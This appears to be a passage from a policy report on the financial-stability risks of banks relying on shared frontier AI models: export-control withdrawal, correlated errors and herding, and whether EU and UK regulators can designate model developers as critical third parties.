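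Fable 5 was different because any British or European firm using it lost access along with everyone else. There is little public evidence of how this affected particular banks, insurers or markets, but the damage was probably small. The model was only three days old, and a bank would normally test a new model for longer than that before giving it important work. Anthropic's older models were also still available as replacements. The firms most affected were likely those that had started using Fable 5 to write code or look for security flaws. The same order would have tested banks much more severely if they had relied on the model for a year.

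A bank could also have lost the model without a contract with Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that the controls could reach internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that automatically sends requests to a restricted model. If Anthropic had found a way to separate users by nationality, an American vendor of complaints software running on Fable 5 might have had to cut off its British customers while still serving American ones.

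In *UK financial regulators’ tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock*, Figueiredo (2026) reports that senior officials at the Bank of England and the FCA sharpened their warnings about AI in speeches after the export block. They questioned whether existing frameworks could manage cyber threats and increasingly autonomous systems.

### One government behind several providers

Using several providers protects a bank if their failures are independent. For a European bank, contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer some protection against a technical fault at one of them, but all three companies are subject to US export controls. During the June suspension, OpenAI also restricted its newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the US administration's request. At first only about 20 customers could use it, and the government had to approve each one, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI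 and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. No bank lost a service it was using, because OpenAI had not yet released the model, but the same government was now limiting access to the newest models of two competing providers.

The restrictions outlasted the June order in one respect. In July, CNBC's sources said the government was deciding which organisations could join the two companies' restricted-access programmes (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The White House called participation voluntary.

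The European Systemic Risk Board adopted its warning on 25 June, while Fable 5 was offline. It said the concentration of leading AI providers outside the EU exposed the Union to strategic dependency and geopolitical risk, and called for measures to secure adequate access to new frontier models. It also warned that limiting access to certain institutions or countries could fragment the EU's single market in finance.

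Critical third-party oversight offers limited help with this kind of withdrawal. If the UK or the EU had designated Anthropic before June, the company would still have had to obey the US order.

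## When many firms' models make the same mistake

A model can give wrong answers while staying online and responding promptly, so the banks using it have no outage to report. If the same model misstates customers' rights in the complaints software of two hundred banks, the mistake affects most of the market, whereas a mistake in one bank's software affects only that bank's customers.

Similar models can cause several kinds of correlated failure. Lenders may underprice the same risky loans or miss the same fraud. Funds may respond to the same news by selling the same asset, which can do harm even if each sale is sensible on its own. The tools that firms use to catch mistakes may also miss the same ones.

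Disagreement between firms normally gives markets some protection. A good borrower whom one bank wrongly rejects can try another, and a fund that sells too cheaply finds a buyer who thinks the price is low. This protection weakens as firms' models become more alike.

### Why shared errors do not average out

Suppose that ten banks each forecast the losses on similar loans. Each forecast has a random error with variance σ², and any two banks' errors have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always move together). The variance of the sum of *n* errors is *n*σ² from the errors themselves plus *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error, which relative to the variance of one error is

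(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

With ten banks and independent errors, this is 0.1. With ρ = 0.6 it is (1 + 9 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.64.

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

If each bank's forecast is typically off by 1 percentage point, the average of ten banks' forecasts is typically off by 0.32 points when their errors are independent. When the correlation between banks' errors (ρ) is 0.6, the average is typically off by 0.8 points. With that correlation, the banking system as a whole would misjudge its losses almost as badly as a single bank does.

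However many models there are, the variance of their average error never falls below ρ times the variance of a single model's error, where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. Adding vendors therefore helps less when their models make similar mistakes. Going from one model to two halves the variance if their errors are independent, but cuts it by only a fifth if ρ = 0.6. If both vendors use the same model, the variance may hardly fall.

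The formula assumes that all the models are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. It also leaves out constant bias. If every model always underestimates losses by half a point, the average will too.

### How alike different models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford and one by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

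| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These are rates of agreement, so the 60% is not a value of ρ. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. This let them calculate a true correlation between errors, which was about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the errors were measured against the human ratings, and a careless human rating makes all the models look wrong in the same direction.

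Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar mistakes on the leaderboards. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. A bank that used one as a backup for the other would have had almost no protection against such errors.

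The models mostly date from 2024 or earlier, and general-knowledge questions differ greatly from credit decisions. The finding about accuracy could also be less worrying than it sounds. Suppose better models halve the variance of each bank's error but raise ρ from 0.6 to 0.8. For ten banks, the variance of the average error falls from 0.64 to 0.41 (0.5 × 0.82), even though the banks share more of the error that remains.

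But the average can hide harm to particular people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' choices had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit, but others may have been good candidates whom similar models all misjudged. Lenders that use similar models could likewise all reject the same creditworthy borrower.

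### When a better model leads to worse decisions

A monoculture exists when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that the algorithm works well in normal times but fails for all of them when conditions change. Credit assessment before the financial crisis is a common example. Lenders' methods had converged, and they failed together when the economy worsened.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a monoculture can also do harm in normal times. In its model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool. Each ranks the candidates using either its own judgement or an algorithm that gives both employers the same ranking. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

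The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on that list. The employer that hires second must also do better when the first employer used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the employers' own judgement but leaves them with worse hires in total if both adopt it. Each employer still gains by adopting it, whether or not the other does.

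A small example shows how this can happen. Two banks can each make one loan, and three companies apply, only one of which will repay. Each bank's staff rank that company first 50% of the time, second 25% of the time and third 25% of the time. A shared model ranks it first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and third 20% of the time. The table shows one bank's chance of lending to the company that will repay.

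| This bank uses | Other bank uses its staff | Other bank uses the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Its staff | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| The shared model | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Switching to the model helps a bank whatever the other does, so both switch. The chance that one of them makes the good loan then falls from 81% to 80%, because both banks use the same list and miss the good company whenever the model ranks it third. Two separate teams would each have assessed it independently. The chance is highest, at 85%, when only one bank uses the model.

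The loss in this example is small, and it disappears once the shared model ranks the good company first more than 62.5% of the time. Later work also suggests the harm is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. In simulations for *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), employers did best with a shared system that combined many algorithms, slightly less well with separate algorithms, and worst with a single shared algorithm.

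The problem may therefore come more from relying on a single assessment than from sharing a system. A bank could ask several models to assess each loan and combine their answers, but that would help less if the models make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found. These results all come from mathematics or simulated hiring, and they mostly concern normal conditions. A combined system could still fail at every bank in a recession if all its models had learned from data from the same good years.

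### The same reaction

If many funds' models signal a sale on the same news, few buyers are left, and the price may fall further than the news justifies. The lower price can then set off more selling. Bank of England Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that the Bank plans to focus its tests of AI on "herding" that could amplify selloffs (Insurance Journal, 2026). In June she warned that correlation between AI agents could make market swings sharper and faster (The Next Web, 2026).

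Economists often define herding more narrowly, as ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested whether language models do this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They repeated a 2009 experiment that had tested 32 finance professionals, replacing the people with Meta's Llama 3, Amazon's Nova Pro and two Claude models.

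In the simplest version, an asset starts at a price of 50 and will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The models followed their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals.

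This was partly because the models reasoned badly. In one round of a more complicated version, most of the earlier trades were purchases and the price had risen to 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it decided to sell. But it hadn't accounted for the information in the earlier purchases, which raised the expected value to 83, so buying would have been more profitable.

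Hansen and Lee then gave the models guidance on how to maximise profit. In their newer results (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, 2026), the guided models herded in 47% of decisions, compared with about 6% for the professionals and none for the unguided models. The guidance also raised the models' average expected payoff from 3.8 to 15, so a real trading firm would have a strong incentive to write similar instructions.

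Small details also affected decisions. When red meant a good signal and green a bad one, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99% to 51%. If a quirk like this appeared in real trading, it might affect every firm using the model.

The results provide little evidence about whether firms' models would sell at the same time, because each trader in the experiment had its own signal. Real trading models may process the same news and reach the same conclusion, so they could all sell at once even if each relied on its own analysis. Hansen and Lee deliberately left monoculture out of their study. They also say that effects on whole markets have yet to appear, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

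Simulated markets have given less reassuring results. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI traders in a simulated auction showed pronounced behavioural biases that together produced familiar market-wide patterns. The paper suggests that regulators could require stabilising instructions in the models' prompts. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) argues that the risk depends less on the models' intelligence than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them. For instance, a model that only advises a fund manager cannot sell anything until the manager agrees. Gong's argument is conceptual, and the paper's data do not validate the full theoretical model behind it.

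In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a simulation project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will compare simulated portfolio managers that run on language models with others that follow fixed rules. Its aims include finding out what makes the managers' decisions correlated, whether stress amplifies the effect, and which interventions change their behaviour. The BIS had no results to report at launch. The simulation may show which conditions are dangerous, but only data from real trading could show how often those conditions occur.

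### The same blind spot

Firms increasingly use AI to check AI. The vendor of the complaints software, for example, could have a second model review each draft before staff see it. Suppose the first model gets 10% of replies wrong, and the second misjudges 10% of the replies it reviews. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1), so the reviewer catches nine out of ten bad replies. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong in 6.4% (0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9), and the reviewer catches fewer than four out of ten.

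When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake. As a result, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply the same variance formula to monitoring tools in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They are also Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, and Lee co-wrote the herding study. If many monitors run on one foundation model, adding copies cannot reduce their combined error below the part they share, and reducing it further requires monitors that work differently.

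Criminals could exploit a blind spot shared by banks' fraud filters. Once they found a kind of payment that one bank's filter missed, they could try it at every bank with a similar filter. Each bank would see few alerts and could easily conclude that fraud was low.

### A shock that more firms cannot dilute

Nagaraj and Lee also model the wider risk from AI agents that run on the same foundation model. Each agent's loss is the sum of its own random loss, which averages μ, and a shared shock that costs every agent *M* with probability *p*. As the number of agents grows, their own losses average out to μ, but the shared shock does not average out.

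They measure risk by expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. If the shock is no more likely than that, the expected shortfall of the average loss approaches

*M* × *p* / 0.05 + μ

Suppose the shock costs 100 and has a 1% chance of occurring, and each agent loses 2 on average for its own reasons. The shock then accounts for a fifth of the worst 5% of cases, so as the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall approaches 100 × 0.01 / 0.05 + 2 = 22. Without the shock, it would approach 2.

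This result against diversification follows almost directly from the assumptions. If a shock hits every agent equally and at once, as in the earlier calculation for outages, adding agents cannot dilute it. Nagaraj and Lee do not estimate how likely or how costly such shocks are for real models, which is what matters in practice. All their figures are illustrative.

One simulation calculates how large a buffer each agent would need against its recoverable losses. A lone agent needs $2,245. In a group of 256, each agent needs $153 if the agents are independent and $782 if they share a model. Sharing a model makes the buffer about five times as large, though still about a third of what a lone agent needs.

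Losses can rise across a whole group of agents even if no two use the same model. Suppose that a fraction λ of the other agents' average loss passes through to each agent, perhaps because they act on one another's outputs. If the average loss would be μ without this effect, it becomes μ / (1 − λ) with it. When μ is 2 and λ rises from 0.2 in calm conditions to 0.6 under stress, the average loss doubles from 2.5 to 5. Nagaraj and Lee call the idea that λ rises under stress a conjecture, and no experiment has yet tested it.

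### Caps and surcharges

In this model, an accidental fault does not become more likely when more firms adopt the same AI model, but an attack does. The attacker can target either the shared AI model or a single firm. Attacking the shared AI model does more harm as more firms use it, but the cost of the attack stays the same. Above some number of firms, the shared AI model therefore becomes the better target. With Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative figures, that number is 36 for an attacker who wants money and fears being identified, but only 5 for one who mainly wants to cause damage. The attacker also tries harder as the number of firms grows, so the risk to each firm rises.

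Nagaraj and Lee conclude that assessing concentration, which they say DORA and the UK regime require, is not enough. They propose caps on how far firms can rely on one shared provider, and a surcharge that rises with that reliance. The surcharge would resemble the extra capital that the world's most systemically important banks must hold. The economic argument is that each new customer makes the provider a more attractive target for attacks that would hurt all its other customers, but doesn't pay for that added risk.

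The argument is weakest in assuming that an attack costs the same however many customers the provider has. A provider with more customers can spend more on security, and in Nagaraj and Lee's formula, stronger defences raise the number of firms at which an attack becomes worthwhile. If defences improve fast enough, new customers might not increase the risk to existing ones. For accidental faults, the model does not justify a per-firm charge that rises with the number of firms, because the expected shortfall per agent levels off.

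A cap would also protect better against outages and attacks than against shared mistakes. Suppose that ten banks use one model and a cap makes five of them switch to another developer's. An outage or attack at one developer would then hit five banks instead of ten. But if banks with the same model make identical errors, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the average error across the ten banks falls by only 20%.

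A surcharge could push some banks to a less accurate model. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, employers collectively made the best hires when each used a recent model, even though recent models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. A surcharge would also be hard to calculate while the registers of information do not identify models.

### Finding errors that no single firm can see

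The AI Consortium has studied how AI could spread problems between firms. According to the Bank of England's minutes of October 2025, its members identified three drivers of contagion:

- Firms use similar vendors, models, strategies and data, so their trades may move together and make markets more volatile.
- Firms depend on a few critical vendors, any of which could become a single point of failure.
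- Firms use the same or similar models, so errors are correlated and flaws spread quickly.

Members gave the example of firms whose code becomes very similar because the same models help write it. This may be a more immediate risk than AI trading, given how widely UK firms already use coding agents.

By June 2026 the group was distinguishing fast contagion from slow contagion. An outage can cause visible problems within minutes. According to the Bank of England's minutes, correlated errors may instead build up gradually and be noticed only when somebody compares firms. Members thought that tests might therefore need to cover several firms at once to be effective, and they preferred simulated crises to forecasts of specific outcomes. They also discussed customers' own AI tools, which could change many people's behaviour at the same time. For instance, if popular assistants all advised savers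 to leave the same bank, that bank could lose deposits very quickly. These are the members' views, not Bank or FCA policy.

Supervisors would miss a shared mistake if they compared only banks' total defaults. Suppose that several banks use a model that approves slightly too many bad loans. Each bank sees its defaults rise but finds that it is about average, because its competitors have made the same mistake. A supervisor could instead test each bank's model on the same set of past loan applications, using ones that have known outcomes and were not in the models' training data, and record which ones each model gets wrong. The overlap would provide an estimate of ρ for the models that banks actually use.

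## How a provider is designated, and whether model developers qualify

Regulators in the EU and the UK can oversee a supplier directly only after the authorities have designated it. Until then, they can question the banks that use a model but have little power over the company that makes it. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, European officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the EU's criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

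### The EU procedure

The ESAs start with the registers of information, which they combine to see which suppliers many firms have in common. Together with national authorities, they then assess the suppliers against four criteria in Article 31 of DORA:

1. how badly a large-scale failure of the supplier would affect financial services, given the number of firms that use it and the value of their assets
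2. how important its customers are, including how many are systemically important institutions and how closely other firms are connected to them
3. how much firms rely on it for critical or important functions, whether they buy from it directly or through a subcontractor
4. how hard it would be to replace, given the alternatives on the market and the cost and risk of moving to one.

A function is critical or important if disrupting it would materially harm a firm's finances, the soundness or continuity of its services, or its compliance with the terms of its authorisation. Each firm decides which of its functions meet that definition.

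A second law, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502, divides the assessment into two stages. The ESAs first screen suppliers against numerical thresholds, then look more closely at those that meet them. The main threshold is 10%, both for the share of financial firms that use the supplier for critical or important functions and for those firms' share of total assets.

Suppose there are 2,000 banks, and many of them use one developer's models.

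| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that use the models for anything | 1,000 (50%) | 1,200 (60%) |
| Banks that use them for a critical or important function | 100 (5%) | 300 (15%) |
| Those banks' share of all bank assets | 8% | 35% |

This year the developer is below 10% on both measures, even though half of all banks are its customers. Next year it is above 10% on both, although its customer base has grown by only a fifth. A developer can therefore approach the threshold without attracting many new customers, if existing ones start to use its models for more important work.

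The ESAs notify each supplier they assess as critical, which then has six weeks to reply with a reasoned statement. In the first round, according to ESMA, the ESAs reviewed these replies before making their final decisions. DORA requires the ESAs to update the list of critical suppliers every year, but the November 2025 list was still current at the start of December 2026.

A supplier that is not on the list can also apply for designation, and the ESAs then decide whether it qualifies, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. AI developers might use this route. Business Quarter reports that Marc Andries, who directs the ESAs' joint oversight under DORA, indicated in Paris that AI companies had expressed interest in coming under the framework.

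### The UK procedure

The UK test is whether, in the Treasury's opinion, a supplier's failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. There are no numerical thresholds, but the Treasury must consider how much the supplier's services matter to essential activities, and how many financial firms use them and of what types.

The Treasury could hardly judge the threat without considering substitutability, even though it is not one of these two factors. Losing a supplier does little harm if its customers can switch the same day.

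HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) sets out the usual steps:

1. The regulators recommend a supplier. The Treasury can also act without a recommendation.
2. If the Treasury sees merit in the case, it writes to the supplier, which usually has three months to respond in writing. The Treasury must consult the regulators, and may consult other departments.
3. The Treasury weighs the evidence and generally decides within another three months.
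4. It makes regulations that name the company and set the date on which the designation takes effect. Parliament does not debate or approve them.

Designation takes about six months from the recommendation. The regulators regularly review the list and can recommend removing a company, which may take less time if everyone agrees.

In its decision letter, the Treasury tells the company which services it considers material. The regulators periodically review this list and can change it. They could therefore extend their oversight to a new service from an existing CTP without waiting for new regulations.

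### The suppliers on the two lists

| Main business | EU list, November 2025 | UK list, July and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Financial data and business software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk, SAP | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Broadridge |
| Payment technology | None | Bottomline, Form3 |
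| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services | None |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion | None |
| Telecoms | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange | None |

When the EU list came out, HSF Kramer suggested that it offered insight into which suppliers the UK might choose. All four providers the Treasury designated in July were on the list, but Bloomberg was the only one of the five designated in November that was.

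The EU list covers a wide range of businesses but leaves gaps. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) argues that some companies not on it could also meet the four criteria, and points to an outage at Cloudflare on the day the list was published. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, is on neither list, but its outage disrupted ChatGPT among other services. A bank could have lost access to a model as a result, though few people there would think of Cloudflare as one of their AI suppliers.

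Wraight reports that the UK government expects to designate only a small number of suppliers, although the law sets no limit. That approach would leave room for a few model developers, but not for dozens of vendors that build software on their models.

### Whether access to a model is an ICT service

The EU can designate only companies that supply ICT services. If model access did not count as an ICT service, it would fall under the EBA's September guidelines instead, and the developer could not become a CTPP, no matter how many banks relied on it.

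DORA defines an ICT service broadly, as a digital or data service supplied through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* gives cloud computing, software and data analytics as examples. API access to a frontier model seems to fit the definition easily, since a bank pays for continuing use of the developer's machines, much as it would for a data analytics service.

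An open-weight model is a harder case, because a one-off download is probably not an ongoing service. If another company hosts the model for the bank, that company is the supplier. A third of Europe's banks could therefore use a developer's open-weight model without the developer being a supplier to any of them.

The UK regime isn't limited to technology, so the Treasury doesn't have to decide what counts as ICT. But its test also concerns services that a company provides to financial firms, so open-weight developers would probably fall outside both regimes unless they sold hosting or support.

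Even when model access is clearly an ICT service, whether it counts towards the thresholds depends on how each bank uses it. One bank may use a model to screen payments for fraud, and another may use the same model to summarise meetings. Only the first is likely to classify the function as critical or important. The developer may not know how either bank uses the model.

### A developer that sells directly to banks

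A hypothetical developer, Alder, sells API access directly to financial firms. Each customer records its contract with Alder in its register, so the ESAs can easily count the customers. They still need to determine how many use Alder's models for critical or important functions.

Suppose Alder has twelve customers in finance, including four of the largest banks, which use its models to screen payments for fraud. Twelve is far fewer than 10% of all firms, but the four banks are systemically important and could hold well over 10% of all assets. The ESAs' decision could therefore depend on how they combined these measures. The Treasury would have more freedom, and could find that a failure at Alder would force four large banks to hold back payments and that this could threaten confidence in the system.

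Suppose instead that Alder has 500 customers, which use its models only to draft documents and write code. It would probably fail the EU's screening, because those uses would count only if the banks had classified them as critical. The Treasury could in principle consider the combined effect of these uses, but it would need evidence that losing the models would do serious harm across the system. That would be hard to show if staff could go back to doing this work without them.

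The ESAs would also ask whether the banks could replace Alder. The registers contain each bank's own estimate of how easy that would be, and a bank that has another developer's model ready will probably say it is easy. The ESAs would still have to check whether the second developer could serve all the banks leaving Alder at once.

Published evidence suggests that no developer clearly meets either test yet. The officials in Paris spoke of developers qualifying in future, and PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports a signal that DORA could "eventually" apply to them. In April, the Bank of England considered that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk. Neither authority has published a count of the firms that use each developer's models for critical functions, so outsiders cannot check how close the largest developers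 are to meeting the tests.

### A developer that sells through a designated cloud

A second imaginary developer, Birch, sells its models only through a cloud platform run by a company that is already a designated provider. Banks pay the cloud company and have no contract with Birch. Their registers list the cloud company as the direct supplier and Birch, if at all, as a subcontractor.

Birch could still qualify in the EU, because the third criterion includes indirect reliance through subcontractors. But the registers have gaps. If some banks list Birch and others list only the cloud company, the ESAs will underestimate how many banks depend on Birch.

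The UK test refers to the services a company provides to financial firms. Birch could argue that it provides its service to the cloud company, which then provides a different service to banks. The Treasury could answer that banks choose Birch's model by name and send it their data. Neither argument is obviously right, and the Treasury has not yet had to settle the question for a model developer.

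The Treasury has, however, designated a company that depends on cloud platforms. Form3, which supplies payment technology, runs its services across several cloud providers, according to Wraight. The Treasury designated it four months after the largest cloud companies, so it evidently did not think that overseeing those companies was enough to cover the software running on their platforms. The comparison is limited, because Form3 sells its services directly to financial firms.

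Even if the authorities do not designate Birch, they can ask the cloud company about it. Morgan Lewis suggests that EU overseers may examine suppliers further down the chain more closely by assessing how designated providers manage subcontracting. In the UK, the regulators could treat the cloud company's model-hosting service as systemic once enough banks relied on it. They could then ask the company how it would cope with a surge in demand and how much notice it gives customers before a model changes.

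The cloud company may be unable to answer other questions. It runs copies of Birch's model, but Birch trained the model and decides when to replace it. If several banks found the same unexplained error, the cloud company could confirm that its machines were working and refer the banks to Birch. It would also have little say if Birch withdrew the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

The published lists name companies, so they do not show whether model hosting is already among the services under oversight. Google Cloud EMEA Limited is a CTP, and Google sells its Gemini models through its cloud business, but the designation does not mean that regulators oversee Gemini or that this company trains the models.

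The same problem arises with cloud providers. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that some names on the EU list are European subsidiaries and that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. The UK list includes a Luxembourg cloud company owned by Amazon and an Irish one owned by Microsoft. With a frontier model, most of the decisions that matter to a bank are likely to be made at the developer's headquarters, so an authority that designated only a regional sales company could end up overseeing people who cannot answer its questions.

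### The Treasury Committee's recommendation and the replies

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of the year. The committee said it was not clear why the Treasury had been so slow to use its powers. It also wanted the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee to monitor progress and, if necessary, use its own power to make recommendations to the Treasury.

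The recommendation was not binding because, as HFW's *AI in financial services* notes, the committee has no power to impose legal obligations. According to HSF Kramer, the Treasury had already told the committee in November 2025 that the first designations would come within twelve months. The timetable therefore mostly existed before the committee's report, which added a call to include AI providers.

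The committee published the replies in April. The Treasury said it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury did not commit to designating AI companies. In Regulation Tomorrow's summary, the FCA's reply covers its work with firms, its facilities for testing AI and its existing rules, but not designation.

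The Bank of England gave the fullest answer. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She wrote that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if its failure would pose a risk to financial stability. Firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that presented systemic risk, she wrote, but the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". She said the Financial Policy Committee would continue to monitor how the regime was working, but did not say that it would use its power to make recommendations.

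The committee and the Bank disagreed mainly about timing. Both accepted that an AI provider could legally be designated, and neither claimed that one had already become as important to banks as the large cloud companies. The committee wanted the major providers designated by a fixed date. The Bank wanted the decision to depend on evidence of what would happen if a provider failed, and thought the evidence so far did not show a systemic risk.

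By July the committee had softened its position, saying only that the government "may need to consider" designating specific AI firms. Lewis Silkin reports that the committee wanted this monitored closely so that the UK would not be vulnerable if a major provider failed.

The Treasury has therefore carried out the cloud part of the January recommendation but not the AI part. Even if it started now, it would struggle to complete the AI part by the end of December. A developer that received the Treasury's letter this week would usually have until March to respond, and the decision could come as late as June 2027.

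### The case for acting early

Banks can adopt a model much faster than the authorities can designate its developer. In the EU's first round, the ESAs collected the yearly registers in the spring and published the list in November. On that schedule, if a bank starts to depend on a model just after the spring report, the dependence will not appear in the data until the following spring. The developer could join the list that November at the earliest, about eighteen months after the bank started to depend on the model. In the UK, the six-month process starts only after the regulators have gathered enough evidence for a recommendation.

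Overseers also need time to learn how a developer works. If they start only once hundreds of banks depend on it, their first serious contact with its engineers could be during an outage. Starting earlier would let them find out who to call and what information the company can produce while mistakes would still do little harm.

Central banks have become more concerned about this dependence. In November the ECB warned that banks and funds were concentrating their activities with a few American AI suppliers, and described how a computer failure could then spread, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*. But it advised financial institutions to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to arrange fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, neither of which requires anyone to designate a developer.

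The law also limits how early the authorities can act. The Treasury has to assess the services a company provides to financial firms, so a designation based only on what banks might do in two years would be hard to justify. An early designation could also achieve very little, because the UK regulators would have nothing to oversee if the developer provided no systemic services.

The UK test uses the word "could", however, so the Treasury does not have to show that a failure is likely or that the system would collapse. If several large banks had begun to move payment screening onto one model, the Treasury could reasonably count that as a threat before all of them had finished. The authorities can also prepare before any provider meets the tests, for example by adding model names to the registers, which would shorten the delay while staying within the law.

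### The case for waiting

Most firms still use AI mainly for low-stakes internal work, such as drafting emails, where a model's failure would not endanger the financial system. This is probably the best reason to wait before designating model developers, and it matches the EU's focus on critical or important functions. But each firm judges importance only for itself, so the authorities would need to look beyond firms' own labels to notice a widely shared tool such as a coding assistant.

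Firms can also choose between several developers, so one failure may not leave them without a model if they can switch in time. But the authorities designated four cloud companies even though they compete with one another. Switching may well be easier for a model than for a bank's entire data store, since some software can change models through a few settings. Where switching is easy, it counts against designation under the EU's fourth criterion. Banks would still have to test whether the new model does the work equally well.

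Designation costs money and takes up scarce staff. PayTechLaw puts the ESAs' operational supervision at about 30 supervisors from 2026, or roughly 1.6 for each of the 19 providers. Adding three model developers would reduce this to about 1.4. National authorities also contribute staff to the examination teams, so the actual ratios are higher, but few of those staff probably have experience with frontier models. Developers would face costs too, which a large company could absorb more easily than a small one. These are good reasons to designate few developers but weaker reasons to designate none, because the authorities could start with the one or two that matter most.

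Customers may still mistake designation for approval, despite the disclaimer in Economic Secretary Rachel Blake's July letter to the committee, which Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) summarises. A bank's lawyers will understand the distinction, but a developer's sales team may be less careful to explain it. AI companies have shown interest in the EU framework, perhaps partly because it could help them sell to banks. They could equally want to deal with one overseer early and help shape its requirements.

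Removing a developer from the list could be misread in the same way. The Treasury can end a designation once a company is no longer critical, which makes an early mistake easier to correct. But customers might take the removal as a sign of trouble at the developer when banks had only moved their important work to another model.

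## What a designated provider must do

The UK regulators have written binding rules for every critical third party (CTP), with deadlines counted from when a designation takes effect. In the EU, an overseer assesses each provider's risk management and sends it recommendations, which the provider can decline if it explains why.

Neither regime has separate duties for AI companies. To see how the existing duties would apply, suppose the Treasury has designated Alder, the imaginary developer that sells model access directly to banks. Four of the largest banks use its model to screen payments for fraud, and the regulators treat that access as a systemic third-party service.

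### The UK rules

The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA have each issued a set of rules imposing the same obligations. The PRA's version (2024) starts with six Fundamental Rules, which require a CTP to act with integrity, use due skill and care, be prudent, manage risk effectively, control its affairs responsibly and be open with the regulators. The duty to be open covers every service a CTP provides to financial firms, while the other five cover only systemic services. If Alder also sold banks a coding assistant that wasn't systemic, it would still have to tell the regulators anything about the assistant that they would reasonably expect to know.

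The regulators explain the rules in joint guidance, *Operational resilience* (Bank of England, 2024). For example, they expect a provider to give notice if it plans to make major changes to a systemic service or discontinue it. Being prudent includes having enough money, staff and technology to keep the service running in a crisis. For Alder, that would include enough processors to run the model.

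Eight more detailed requirements apply only to systemic services.

| Requirement | What a CTP must do | What this could mean for Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Appoint a contact for the regulators and give staff clear responsibilities | Find someone who understands both the model and financial regulation, and who can answer the phone at night during an incident |
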